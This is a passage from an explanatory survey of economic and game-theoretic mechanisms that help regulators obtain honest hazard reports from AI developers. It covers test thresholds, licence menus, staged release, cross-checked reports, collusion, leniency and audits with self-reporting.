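An overseer that knows the base rate may care less about this guarantee. In the running example, where 5% of systems are hazardous, a test that kept away every developer with a hazardous system and passed 80% of the safe ones would give the overseer an expected payoff of 0.76, compared with 0.5 from approving blindly. A looser test that let in a few hazardous systems and passed nearly all the safe ones might do even better.

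The FDA doesn't limit drug companies' profits, so the scheme would require new regulatory powers. For an AI system, a limit on the number of users might serve the same purpose as a limit on profits, and it would also reduce the damage from a wrong approval.

### Choosing the pass mark

Most regulators can only approve or refuse, so their main tool is the threshold for approval. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies an overseer that sets this threshold for the *p-value*, the probability that a product no better than the existing standard would produce results at least as good as those observed. A higher threshold makes the test easier to pass. Each developer knows how effective its product is and decides whether to apply and how many people to include in its trial, which has a fixed cost plus a cost per person.

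The overseer can make two kinds of error. It may approve a product that is worse than the standard or fail to approve one that is better. When the developer of a good product never applies, Hossain and colleagues count that as the second kind of error, even though the overseer never sees the product.

Both errors depend on a *critical threshold*, at which a developer whose product only matches the standard is indifferent between applying and staying out. Such a product passes with a probability equal to the threshold, however large the trial, so its developer would run the smallest trial allowed. The critical threshold is therefore

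$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{fixed cost} + \text{cost of the smallest trial}}{\text{revenue from approval}}.$$

When the threshold is below the critical value, no developer with a bad product applies, so there are no wrong approvals, but some developers with slightly better products can't cover their costs and don't apply either. Above the critical value, every developer with a good product applies, but so do some with bad ones. As the threshold rises further, the overseer wrongly approves more bad products and misses fewer good ones. The overseer should therefore never set the threshold below the critical value, because that loses good products without keeping out any more bad ones. How far above it to set the threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other.

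An overseer that looks only at its applicants can misjudge the effect of changing its test. When it loosens the test, developers with marginally good products start to apply, and many of those products fail. The failure rate among good applicants can therefore rise even though more good products are approved. Hossain and colleagues show this in simulations where many products are only slightly better than the standard.

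They also compare the critical threshold with public figures on drug costs and revenues. For cancer drugs, they use a median fixed cost of about $650 million and lifetime revenues of perhaps $10 billion to $15 billion. The critical threshold is then close to 5%, the level regulators commonly use. They find a similar match for heart drugs. For a cancer drug with revenue of about $5 billion, the threshold would be between 10% and 20%, which suggests the 5% rule discourages some effective drugs with small markets.

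This match is weaker evidence than it looks. The fixed cost includes research and development, much of which a company has already paid for when it decides whether to run the final trials. Bates and colleagues count only those trials, at $50 million. With revenue of $10 billion, their figure gives a critical threshold of 0.5%, while $650 million gives at least 6.5%. The FDA also normally expects two successful trials, which is far stricter than a single test at 5%. The comparison also doesn't measure whether companies with doubtful drugs stayed out.

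Hossain and colleagues recognise that a looser threshold might tempt companies to seek approval for ineffective drugs with large markets. They argue that the market and later monitoring would usually expose such a drug before it earned that much. This is less reassuring for a hazard that causes harm before anyone notices it.

### Rules that a menu of tests can enforce

So far, "bad" has meant falling short on a single scale, but rules for AI systems often have several parts. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* which of these rules an overseer can enforce by offering a menu of licences. As in Bates and colleagues' scheme, a provider pays a fee and earns an amount that depends on its test results. The overseer sees only the system's outputs. It wants a provider to find some licence worth the fee if and only if the provider meets the rule.

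A rule might require a system to answer more than 60% of questions correctly for each of two groups of users. System A gets 90% right for one group and 40% for the other, and system B does the reverse, so both break the rule. But a provider that sends each question to A or B at random gets 65% right for each group and complies.

No menu can handle this case. The expected value of a licence for the random mixture is the average of its values for A and B, so if no licence is worth the fee for A or B, none is worth it for the mixture. The same is true of any honestly built system with the same results, because the overseer can't tell it from the mixture. The overseer must therefore either let in a provider that breaks the rule or turn away one that meets it.

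Singh and colleagues prove that this is the only real obstacle. A suitable menu exists if and only if mixing systems that break the rule always gives another system that breaks it. The set of forbidden results must also include its own boundary, so a system exactly at the limit counts as failing. They call such a set *credal*, a term from the theory of imprecise probability.

A rule about an average passes this test because if two systems each cause harm in more than 1% of conversations, so does any mixture of them. Checklists usually fail it, because a system breaks the rule by failing any one item, but a mixture of two systems that fail different items can pass every item. Rules about the worst-served group fail for the same reason.

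An overseer can keep out all bad providers by treating every mixture of forbidden systems as forbidden, but this also keeps out some good ones. It can instead replace the rule with a similar one about a weighted average. In the example, system A would score 65% on an equally weighted average, the same as a system that gets 65% for each group, so the new rule would be enforceable but would no longer protect the group the overseer was worried about.

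Singh and colleagues tested the theory on simulated providers. In one experiment, an overseer that compared a provider's results with three forbidden patterns one at a time gave a licence to a provider whose results mixed all three, while an overseer that also checked for mixtures did not. In another experiment, the researchers compared two image classifiers on photographs of birds, where the background is a misleading clue. The fee was 15 and the maximum licence 250. The classifier trained to rely less on the background reached the maximum, and the other never recovered its fee. These experiments confirm the mathematics, but they don't show how real companies would respond.

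### A limited release first

An overseer can also learn about a product by letting a small number of people use it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that can release an AI system to some users in one period and then, depending on what happens, to everyone or no one in the next. A larger first release is more likely to reveal whether the system harms society, but it also exposes more people to any harm. The developer bears only a tiny share of that harm and tends to expect less of it than the public does.

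Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the damage. A tax on actual damage fails here because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. A tax on expected damage could work if the regulator adjusted it for the developer's optimism, but the regulator can't observe what the developer believes. If it asked, developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages:

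1. The regulator either allows full release, if the expected harm is small enough, or sets a maximum number of users for a trial release.
2. After everyone has seen the results, the regulator either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

To set the maximum, the regulator weighs the expected benefit of a better-informed decision later against the expected harm during the trial, using society's beliefs about both. Suppose this calculation gives 25,000 users (the numbers here are invented). A developer that would prefer 56,000 releases to exactly 25,000, and so does a more optimistic developer that would prefer to release to everyone. Every developer in the model wants at least as large a trial as the regulator does, so they all release to the maximum, and the regulator never has to find out how optimistic each one is.

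In this model, developers of all types behave alike, so the overseer learns only from the trial, not from a developer's decision to take part. The trial is assumed to be public. A second assumption is that withdrawal ends the harm completely, which is plausible for a service that the developer runs on its own computers, but not for an AI model whose weights people have already downloaded.

### Who decides when testing stops

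When the developer pays for the test, it usually also decides when to stop. The developer wants to stop as soon as it has a pass, while the overseer would often prefer more data because it isn't paying. With a conventional test, stopping at the first pass raises the false positive rate. If the developer checks a two-sided 5% test after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, the false positive rate is about 14% rather than 5%.

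Bates and colleagues extend their licences to deal with this. After each batch, the overseer multiplies the value of the developer's licence by an e-value for that batch. In the $10 million example, a pass could multiply it by 16 and a failure by 0.21. Each number is the probability of that result for a good drug divided by its probability for a bad one. A developer that fails its first trial is left with a licence worth $2.1 million. It can keep that and leave, or pay another $10 million and stake the combined $12.1 million on a second trial. The overseer never sets another pass mark. A developer with a bad drug can't expect to get back more than it stakes, whenever it stops, so the overseer can safely let it choose when to stop.

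That protects the overseer from bad developers, but it doesn't make good ones test for as long as the overseer would like. Shi and colleagues mention a proposal by McClellan (2022) to adjust the approval threshold as testing proceeds, to give developers a reason to continue. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), whom they also cite, examine who should decide when testing stops.

### Submitting the best of several tests

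All of these schemes work less well if a developer runs several tests in private and submits only the best result. The size of the problem depends on how much each extra test costs.

If every attempt costs the full $10 million, the cost still deters bad developers. With approval worth $100 million, each extra attempt adds at most $5 million to a bad developer's expected earnings, so more attempts increase its expected loss. Licences based on e-values still deter bad developers for the same reason, since the best of several licences can't be worth more than all of them together.

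But suppose the $10 million mostly pays for setting up the test, and each repeat costs $100,000. A bad developer can then repeat the test until its product passes. This takes 20 attempts on average and costs about $12 million, which leaves a profit of $88 million. The overseer sees an application and a passing result, and takes the application as proof that the product is good.

Repeating a drug trial is expensive because the company has to recruit new patients, but repeating an automated test of an AI system may require little more than computing time. Repeating a test helps the developer only if results vary between attempts, but the developer can produce variation by changing the prompts or submitting a slightly different version of the system.

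Hidden repeat trials also do harm where bad developers were already applying. In the $1 billion example, if every company runs five trials and submits only the best result, a bad drug passes 23% of the time instead of 5%. The share of approved drugs that are bad rises from 56% to 82%.

None of the five models allows for hidden tests. The main model of Bates and colleagues has a single trial, and their extension to several batches counts every result. Their "either of two trials" rule shows what happens when one success is enough, but the regulator knows about both trials. In the model of Hossain and colleagues, developers choose the size of a trial but can't choose among trials. They argue that a good threshold discourages selective reporting as long as data are expensive, which isn't the case when tests are cheap to repeat. Singh and colleagues let providers mix systems, but assume that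 the overseer obtains a fair sample of the results. Guerreiro and colleagues make the results public. Shi and colleagues require that a bad product pass a 5% test no more than 5% of the time, and taking the best of five attempts violates this requirement. They do cite McCloskey and Michaillat (2024), who calculated pass marks that remain reliable when researchers report selectively.

An overseer that knew the number of attempts could correct for them. For ten attempts, it could require a pass at the 0.5% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false pass below 5%. But a developer can't easily prove that it ran only one test. If it could, developers that had run only one would disclose this, and unravelling would expose the rest. The overseer could instead keep the test questions and run the test itself, so that it would know about any repeats, or require developers to register each test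 before they run it. Registration works only if the overseer can discover unregistered tests.

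## Several informed parties: can punishment sustain joint disclosure?

An overseer that can't tell what a developer has left out of its report can compare that report with one from another company that knows about the same hazard. Comparing reports takes far fewer resources than investigating the hazard, but it fails if the companies all tell the same lie.

### Two developers and one meeting

In the running example, 5% of systems are hazardous and the overseer approves only if it puts the probability of a hazard at 10% or less. Suppose two developers have built nearly identical systems, so that either both are hazardous or both are safe, and both developers know which. Each privately reports "safe" or "hazardous". The overseer approves both systems if both developers report "safe", and refuses both if either reports "hazardous".

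If the systems are hazardous, each developer's payoff is:

| | Other reports "hazardous" | Other reports "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports "hazardous" | 0 | 0 |
| Developer reports "safe" | 0 | 1 |

If one developer lies while the other reports honestly, the reports conflict and the overseer refuses approval, so the liar gains nothing. Honest reporting by both is therefore an equilibrium, which is impossible with a single developer. But joint lying is also an equilibrium, because both developers win approval, and they prefer it to joint honesty.

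The honest equilibrium is also fragile, because lying never pays less than the truth and sometimes pays more. A developer that slightly doubts the other's honesty, or its competence, should lie. The overseer can fine both developers an amount $F$ whenever their reports differ. Let $m$ be the chance that the other developer reports "safe" despite the hazard. A lie then brings $m - (1-m)F$ on average and the truth brings $-mF$, so lying doesn't pay if

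$$F \ge \frac{m}{1-2m}.$$

At $m = 5\%$, a fine of about 0.06 is enough, but at 25% it has to be 0.5. Once $m$ reaches 50%, no fine works, because an honest report is then at least as likely as a lie to cause a disagreement.

The threat to refuse must also be credible. When the reports differ, the overseer wants to refuse only if it thinks the probability of a hazard is above 10%. Bayes' rule can't determine that probability if the overseer expects both developers to be honest and accurate, because it then gives differing reports zero probability. The overseer might reason that developers gain from hiding hazards but not from inventing them, so a disagreement probably means that one is hiding a hazard.

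Honest mistakes weaken that inference. If developers miss real hazards as often as they raise false alarms, disagreement is equally likely whether the system is safe or hazardous. The overseer's estimate of the probability of a hazard then stays at 5%, so the overseer prefers to approve. Developers that foresee this will lie. For small error rates, the estimate rises above 10% only if developers miss real hazards more than about 2.1 times as often as they raise false alarms. If 20% of systems were hazardous, this ratio would only have to exceed about 0.44, so the threat is much more credible when the overseer is already suspicious.

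### What each developer knows about the other's report

The threat fails if the second developer hears the first one's report before giving its own. Once the first has called a hazardous system safe, the second wins approval by agreeing and gets nothing by disagreeing. The first developer can predict this, so both say "safe".

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan found the same contrast in more general models in 2001, as Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) recount in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*. Two perfectly informed experts can both tell the truth in equilibrium when they report simultaneously, but not when they report one after the other. Atakan and colleagues show that consulting experts in turn does no harm as long as the second learns nothing about what the first said. An overseer should therefore interview developers separately and publish nothing until it has heard them all.

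Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that when a decision has several dimensions, the decision-maker can also learn about all of them by consulting different experts about different dimensions. Atakan and colleagues point out that this is in tension with cross-checking, because experts who know about different things can't contradict each other.

### Punishing a liar without knowing who lied

When two reports conflict, the overseer knows that somebody lied but not who, so it doesn't know the truth. A response that would punish one lie might reward another. The overseer therefore needs a *uniform punishment*, a single response that leaves the liar worse off whoever lied and whatever they knew.

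In the example with graded safeguards, the overseer wants the safeguards' strength to equal the hazard, which lies between 0 and 1. Developers want safeguards weaker by 0.1, so one developer could credibly report only "low" or "high". With two developers, the overseer can learn the exact hazard by threatening to require safeguards of strength 1 whenever their reports differ. For any hazard below 1, both developers prefer the safeguards they would get by telling the truth.

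However, that punishment is harsh when one developer reports 0.4 and the other 0.5, and the overseer could justify it only by believing that the hazard was as bad as possible. A milder rule is to act on the more alarming report. If only one developer understates the hazard, the safeguards don't change, and a developer that overstates it gets even stronger safeguards. This works even if the two developers aren't equally biased, as long as both want weaker safeguards than the overseer does.

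Atakan and colleagues study a harder case, in which the experts also decide what to find out. Two experts with the same interests each choose a test, and everyone sees which tests they chose. Each expert then privately learns the result of their own test and reports to the decision-maker. If both choose the same test, they see the same result, so if only one of them lies, their reports conflict.

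Their main example has two possible states of the world and four possible decisions, here called A to D. The decision-maker starts with a probability of 0.45 for the second state. The test moves that probability to 0.3 or 0.6, with equal chances.

| Reports | Decision-maker's belief | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the low result | 0.3 | A |
| Both give the high result | 0.6 | D |
| The reports conflict | 0.4 | B or C, at random |

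A single expert would lie here because it prefers D to A after the low result and A to D after the high result. With two experts, if only one lies, the decision-maker chooses randomly between B and C, which is worse for both experts than the honest outcome after either result. The decision-maker is willing to punish them this way because B and C are its best decisions at a belief of 0.4.

Bayes' rule doesn't determine that belief, because conflicts never happen in this equilibrium. The main technical result is that a suitable belief and punishment always exist for the test the experts like best. Earlier arguments, such as the one in Joel Sobel's 2013 survey, depended on the decision-maker having an arbitrarily harsh penalty available.

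#### Whose best outcome?

Under the theorem, both experts can get as much as they would if they could commit in advance to publishing the result of their favourite test. This best outcome for the experts need not involve full disclosure. In the example with four decisions, honest reporting would break down if the experts ran a test that revealed the state with certainty, because the decision-maker would already be choosing what the experts like least in each state and would have nothing worse to threaten them with.

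The approval game shows how little the overseer may gain. Suppose that 20% of systems are hazardous and the two developers choose a common test. The test they like best clears every safe system and 44% of the hazardous ones. Exactly 10% of the systems that clear it are hazardous, so the overseer is just willing to approve them. The developers win approval 89% of the time, compared with 80% under a perfect test. The overseer's average payoff is 0, the same as if it refused every system. If only 5% of systems were hazardous, the developers would prefer to have no test.

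The overseer can often do better in another equilibrium. Atakan and colleagues prove that if the experts gain from informing the decision-maker, then at almost any starting belief there is an equilibrium in which the decision-maker gains too. At the 20% base rate, for example, both developers could run a perfect test and report it honestly, under the threat that the overseer will refuse if they disagree. The overseer would then get 0.8. But the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the developers will settle on, so the overseer has a reason to choose the test rather than leave the choice to them.

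Cross-checking helps nobody when the experts' interests are directly opposed to the decision-maker's. The decision-maker's best choice is then always the worst one for the experts, so an expert who lies benefits from any change in the decision that the lie causes.

### Rivals with opposite interests

Acting on the more alarming report also fails if a developer gains when the overseer refuses a competitor's system. That developer then has a reason to invent hazards, so a disagreement between reports no longer suggests that somebody is hiding a real one.

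Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, studies two senders who know the same fact but want opposite decisions, and who lose more by telling larger lies. In some equilibria the receiver always makes the right decision, but these require the receiver's beliefs to change abruptly between nearly identical reports, and Vaccari rejects them as implausible. In the remaining equilibria, the senders mix truth and lies when the case is close. They are honest in extreme cases, because a lie big enough to change the decision would lose them more than they would gain. Competitors' reports about each other may therefore be more useful for grave hazards than for borderline ones.

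### Repeated dealings

Developers and overseers usually deal with each other more than once, so a developer that hides a hazard today can lose something later. Suppose hiding a hazard once brings a gain of $g$. With probability $d$, the others find out and stop cooperating with the developer from the next period on. Cooperation is worth $v$ per period, which might come from other companies' warnings or from quicker approvals by an overseer that trusts the developer. Let $\delta$ be the weight the developer puts on the next period relative to this one.

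If the others find out, the developer loses $\delta v + \delta^2 v + \delta^3 v + \dots$, which adds up to $\delta v/(1-\delta)$. Hiding the hazard therefore doesn't pay if

$$g \le d \cdot \frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \delta \ge \frac{g}{g + dv}.$$

With $g = 10$ and $v = 1$, the condition is:

| Chance of discovery | Lowest weight on the future that works | Expected length of the relationship |
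|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10/11, or 0.909 | 11 periods |
| 50% | 20/21, or 0.952 | 21 periods |
| 10% | 100/101, or 0.990 | 101 periods |

The last column applies if the only reason to discount the future is that the relationship may end. In practice there are other reasons. A company that discounts at 5% a year and sees a 10% chance each year that the arrangement will collapse has a $\delta$ of about 0.86, which is too low even if discovery is certain.

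The punishment must also last long enough. With a $\delta$ of 0.95 and certain discovery, a suspension of cooperation would have to last 15 periods to outweigh a gain of 10.

The gain from hiding differs between hazards, which limits what an overseer can infer from a good record. If a developer has a $\delta$ of 0.95 and hiding is certain to be discovered, it will disclose any hazard where the gain from hiding is at most 19. It will still hide one where the gain is 20, perhaps after years of honest reports about smaller problems.

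#### When the end is in sight

The threat of punishment disappears in the last period of a relationship, since there is no later cooperation to lose. If everyone knows which period is the last, each developer will hide what it can in that period. Disclosing in the second-to-last period therefore can't preserve any cooperation, so developers hide what they can then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first.

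Ntemos, Pikramenos and Kalouptsidis (2021), in *Dynamic Information Sharing and Punishment Strategies*, prove this for two agents that follow a changing situation. In each period, each agent makes an imperfect observation and decides whether to send it to the other. Sending costs $c$. Receiving the other's observation brings a gain $r$, which depends on how much the observation reduces the receiver's uncertainty. If the game has a known end, neither agent ever shares.

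If the interaction has no known end, the agents can share as long as neither has ever withheld, and stop permanently after the first failure. In the terms used above, withholding once gains $c$, cooperation is worth $r - c$ per period, and discovery is certain, so the condition simplifies to $\delta \ge c/r$. Ntemos and colleagues reach the same condition, taking $r$ as the smallest gain possible while the agents cooperate.

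This gain depends on what the agents already believe, so sharing may hold only for some beliefs. An agent that is nearly certain has little to learn. In simulations with $\delta$ at 0.9 and observations that were right 60% of the time, sharing held for only part of the range of beliefs. Cutting the cost from 0.027 to 0.024 widened that range. Raising one agent's accuracy to 65% narrowed it, because the better-informed agent gained less from the other. A developer with much better safety research than its competitors might similarly see little reason to exchange findings.

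The agents in this model can withhold observations but can't falsify them, and they report to each other rather than to an overseer. Under their strategy, one mistaken detection would end the sharing for good.

#### Imperfect detection

Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) allow for such errors in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*. They model companies that have agreed to tell one another about security breaches. In their simplest case, each company gains $G$ from every other company that discloses, and loses $L$ by disclosing its own breaches. If the companies interact only once, none of them discloses, even though all would be better off if everyone did.

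With ten companies, $G = 2$ and $L = 10$, full disclosure gives each company $9 \times 2 - 10 = 8$, and hiding once saves it 10. If discovery were certain and hiding ended the agreement, a $\delta$ of 10/18, or about 0.56, would be enough to keep every company disclosing. In this case, larger groups can sustain disclosure at a lower $\delta$ because each member loses more if the agreement ends.

Suppose an outside monitor rates every company each period and wrongly accuses an honest one 5% of the time. With ten honest companies, there is a 40% chance of at least one false accusation each period. An agreement that ended at the first accusation would last about 2.5 periods on average.

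Naghizadeh and Liu show that sufficiently patient companies can still sustain nearly full disclosure if they punish more selectively. In their example with two companies, a bad rating for one lowers its future payoff and raises the other's. This works because the ratings suggest which company was dishonest, while two conflicting reports do not. The scheme sometimes punishes honest companies, but total payoffs stay high because it never punishes both at once.

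The companies can also manage without an outside monitor by telling one another whom they suspect. This requires at least three companies, and a company's accusations must never affect its own payoff, so that it has no reason to lie about the others. Naghizadeh and Liu don't calculate how patient the companies must be, which depends on how accurate the monitoring is.

#### Threats that hurt the punisher

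Companies that punish a member by ending an exchange of warnings also lose that member's warnings. They may therefore prefer to forgive the member, and the threat of punishment does little to deter a company that expects forgiveness.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study a decision-maker who depends on one expert. A new question arises each period, and the truth comes out afterwards. The decision-maker could threaten to ignore the expert for good after one lie, but once the expert had lied, both would rather start again. Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore rule out any plan that could lead the two to a point where both would prefer another point in the same plan. They prove that under this restriction the decision-maker can never come close to the payoff it would get from full and honest information, however patient both sides are. The decision-maker has to compromise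 by not always using the expert's information to its own full advantage.

In the running example, with one developer that submits a new system every period, their conditions limit the overseer's average payoff to about 0.907, instead of 0.95. To punish the developer, the overseer has to refuse some systems that are probably safe, but punishing can't leave the overseer worse off than it is in normal times. It therefore has to accept a lower payoff in normal times, which here means approving nearly one in ten of the systems that the developer admits are hazardous. Few overseers would accept that if the hazards were serious.

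Kivinen and Kuzmics assume that the decision-maker has no other source of information. An overseer that hears from several developers loses less when it stops trusting one of them, so its threats to do so should be more credible. A threat to fine a developer should also be more credible, because the overseer loses little by carrying it out. The selective punishment in Naghizadeh and Liu's example also looks fairly robust, because the innocent company gains from it and would lose by forgiving.

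### Collusion

All these arrangements depend on each developer expecting the others to be honest. If the developers agree to hide the hazard, their reports match and the overseer has no grounds to punish anyone. Repeated dealings make this worse, because developers can punish one another for revealing the hazard just as they can for breaking an agreement to disclose it. They could also coordinate a lie through the same channel they need for policing one another's honesty.

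#### Leniency for the first to report

Competition authorities face the same problem with price-fixing cartels, and many offer leniency to the first member that confesses. Suppose two developers have jointly hidden a hazard, and approval is worth 1 to each. If neither confesses, there is still a 10% chance that the hazard comes to light, in which case each pays a fine of 5. Silence is therefore worth $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ to each. If one confesses, both lose their approvals.

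Without leniency, a developer that confesses pays the fine of 5, so neither does. With immunity for the first to confess, a developer that confesses today gets 0. If it waits, it faces some probability $s$ that the other confesses first, which would leave it with −5. Waiting is then worth

$$0.5\,(1-s) - 5s,$$

which is negative when $s$ is more than $1/11$, or about 9%. Each developer therefore has to be at least 91% sure of the other's silence. Leniency does its work here by making the developers distrust each other. If they trust each other completely, immunity alone isn't enough, because silence still pays 0.5 and confession pays nothing.

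A reward can get a developer to disclose even when the developers trust each other completely. If the hazard arises only once, any reward above 0.5, a tenth of the other developer's fine, is enough. But if the developers expect a similar hazard every period and have a $\delta$ of 0.9, continued silence is worth $0.5/(1 - 0.9) = 5$, so the reward would have to exceed the other developer's whole fine. Rewards that large would also tempt developers to accuse each other falsely, so the overseer would have to require evidence it can check.

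#### Insiders

Every employee who knows about a hazard is another informed party, and a company can keep the hazard secret only if they all stay quiet. Suppose 50 people at each of two companies know about a hazard, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling the overseer. The chance that at least one of them tells is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With a fine of 5, the expected penalty is more than 3, while approval is worth 1, so the joint lie isn't worthwhile.

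The assumption of independence makes this figure too optimistic. Colleagues share loyalties and take advice from the same lawyers, and those who own stock in the company also gain from approval. A company can also limit the number of people who know. Legal protection for whistleblowers, however, raises the chance that any one of them speaks.

An insider can also be wrong, or bear a grudge. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, ask when a second source helps a receiver who already hears from a biased one. In their model, the second source has the opposite bias, and larger lies hurt the source that tells them more. The second source restrains the first but adds distortions of its own. The two situations are hard to compare because each has many equilibria, and a sufficiently sceptical receiver can do better with one source than with two. When they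 select equilibria by the same criterion in both situations, the second source helps if lying hurts it enough. This suggests that an employee who risks prosecution or their career by making a false claim is a better check on a developer than an anonymous competitor that risks nothing.

### Warnings between competing AI labs

AI developers may also need to warn each other, since one may see signs of danger before the others do. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting such signs. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

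In this setting, a lab benefits if its warning makes a competitor slow down, so it may want to send one even when it has no real evidence of danger. Suppose a lab has real evidence 10% of the time and always warns when it does, but also sends a false warning half the time when it has none. Only 18% of its warnings are then real. For a competitor to believe a warning is more likely real than false, the lab would have to send false ones less than about 11% of the time when it has no evidence.

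In the model, a lab can cause a similar problem with genuine evidence. If it discloses only what makes the danger look severe, it can undermine trust in shared evidence generally. The model's remedy is demanding, because a warning is as credible as possible only if the competitor can nearly verify the evidence for itself.

The model also contains a "hysteresis trap". Each lab is afraid of losing its place in the race, so it sets its risk threshold for acting too high, and even compelling warnings don't lead to coordinated action. For example, each lab might be willing to pause at a 10% risk if the other paused too, but only at 40% or more if it had to pause alone. Both would then continue after a shared warning of a 30% risk, even though they fully believed it. The labs would need some way to make each one's pause depend on the other's, since better evidence wouldn't solve this problem.

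Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton propose a device of this general kind in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). Players in their model can bind themselves to reveal private information only if the others have made suitable commitments, and can make their actions conditional in the same way. A player therefore doesn't have to fear disclosing first and being taken advantage of. They prove that, under certain conditions, such commitments allow outcomes as efficient as if nobody had private information, without the need for a mediator. The players they have in mind are computer programs that can read one another's code, which makes the commitments credible.

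Labs can't inspect each other that way, but they could approximate the device with a neutral party that releases their evidence only when both have deposited it. The labs could still agree to deposit nothing, and someone would have to check that the files were complete.

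## Audits, fines and lighter penalties for self-reports

If every company that knows about a hazard keeps quiet, the overseer has no conflicting reports to compare. It can still run audits, but these are expensive, so most authorities check only a sample of firms and fine the ones they catch. Many also offer a lower fine to firms that report themselves before an audit. Such an offer can work on a single firm, unlike leniency for cartel members, which works by making them distrust each other.

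### A lower fine for firms that report

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out what this offer achieves. In their model, each firm can commit a harmful act for a gain of $b$, which differs between firms. An authority audits each firm with probability $p$, at a cost of $c$ per audit, and fines each violator it catches an amount $s$. The expected fine for the act is therefore $ps$, so a firm commits it only if $b$ is at least $ps$.

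Now suppose the authority offers a fixed fine $r$ to any firm that admits the act, and promises not to audit that firm. A violator pays $r$ if it reports and expects to pay $ps$ if it doesn't, so it reports if

$$r \le ps.$$

Suppose the authority sets $r$ equal to $ps$. If indifferent firms tell the truth, as Kaplow and Shavell assume, all violators then report. The act still costs a firm $ps$, so the same firms commit it as before, but the authority now has to audit only the firms that report nothing.

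In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 firms would gain enough from the act to commit it. The authority audits 10% of firms at $100,000 each, and the fine is $10 million.

| | No offer | $1 million fine for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 200 | 200 |
| Audits | 100 | 80 |
| Cost of audits | $10 million | $8 million |
| Violations the authority learns about | 20 | 200 |
| Fines collected | $200 million | $200 million |

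Arun Malik independently reached the same conclusion about enforcement costs in a 1993 article on pollution. The saving is small when violations are rare. If only 5% of firms broke the rule, the authority would save 5% of its audit budget. Handling reports also costs money, and in this example the offer costs more than it saves if each fine costs more than about $11,100 to collect.

For an overseer worried about hazards, the fourth row of the table matters more than the third, because without the offer the authority never hears about 180 of the 200 violations. Kaplow and Shavell mention this benefit of self-reporting only in a footnote, where they say early news of a toxic spill may help limit the damage.

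The value of self-reports also depends on how the authority finds violations. When it knows that somebody caused a harm but not who, one confession ends the search. The penalty reduction should then be large at the start, when the chance of catching the culprit is low, and shrink as evidence builds. But where inspectors watch everyone at once, like police at a roadside, confessions save almost no enforcement effort.

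In practice, many violators don't report. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that discounts are often too small, that some firms underestimate the penalty or don't know they have broken a rule, and that others know they are unlikely to be caught. In the example, a firm that thinks it has a 4% chance of being audited expects to pay $400,000 if it stays silent, so it doesn't report itself to get the reduced fine of $1 million.

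### Several levels of harm

A firm may also admit a small problem to hide a bigger one. Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to several harms. A firm that reports harm $i$ pays $r_i$, and the authority then audits it with probability $p_i$. If the audit shows the report was false, the firm pays more, up to a total of $s$, the largest sanction available.

Consider a firm whose true harm carries the highest reporting fine, $\bar r$. By admitting only to harm $i$, it saves $\bar r - r_i$ for certain, but it risks an extra $s - r_i$ if an audit exposes it. To deter this lie, the authority needs $p_i(s - r_i) \ge \bar r - r_i$. Audits cost money, so it chooses the lowest rate that works:

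$$p_i = \frac{\bar r - r_i}{s - r_i}.$$

Suppose the largest sanction is $20 million:

| Report | Fine for reporting | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 0 | 30% |
| Minor hazard | $1 million | 26% |
| Moderate hazard | $3 million | 18% |
| Severe hazard | $6 million | 0 |

A firm with a severe hazard expects to pay $6 million whichever report it makes, so it has no reason to lie. A firm with a moderate hazard pays $3 million if it tells the truth and expects to pay $6 million if it reports no hazard.

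The audit rate falls as the admitted harm rises because a firm that admits more has less left to hide. An authority that mainly audited firms that admitted serious problems would be checking those least likely to be hiding anything. It may still have to inspect a severe hazard to learn how to contain it, but that is separate from checking whether the firm told the truth.

### When a report costs the approval

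In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a firm that reports pays only the fine. A developer seeking approval may also lose the approval. The condition below extends their model to include this loss.

Let approval be worth $V$. A developer that reports a hazard pays $r$ and loses the approval, so its payoff is $-r$. If it stays silent, it keeps $V$ with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$ an audit finds the hazard, and it loses the approval and pays $s$. It reports if $-r \ge (1-p)V - ps$, or

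$$s \ge \frac{r + (1-p)V}{p}.$$

With an audit rate of 10%, no fine for reporting and an approval worth $1 billion, the fine for concealment has to be at least $9 billion. If the audit came only after the developer had earned the $1 billion, and the developer could keep it, the fine would have to be at least $10 billion.

Leniency does little here, because even if $r$ is cut to zero, a developer that reports still loses $V$, which is much larger. If the fine for concealment were capped at $2 billion, the overseer would have to pay the developer $700 million to report. Such payments would also attract developers whose hazardous systems were never worth much.

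The overseer can do more by changing what happens after a report. Suppose the developer may repair the hazard and resubmit, and the delay costs it $D$. Reporting then leaves it with $V - D - r$, and the condition becomes

$$s \ge \frac{r + D}{p} - V.$$

If the delay costs $100 million, the required fine drops from $9 billion to zero, because a 10% chance of losing a billion-dollar approval is already an expected loss of $100 million. If the delay costs $200 million, the required fine is $1 billion. The lighter penalty works only for hazards that the developer can repair and whose repair the overseer can verify. It also gives the developer less reason to prevent hazards, since admitting one later costs less.

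### What a firm can pay

Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a high fine can replace frequent audits. In the example with 1,000 firms, a fine of $50 million and an audit rate of 2% would deter the same firms as before, with 16 audits instead of 80. Kaplow and Shavell therefore set the fine for concealment as high as the firm's wealth allows. An AI law may also set a maximum fine.

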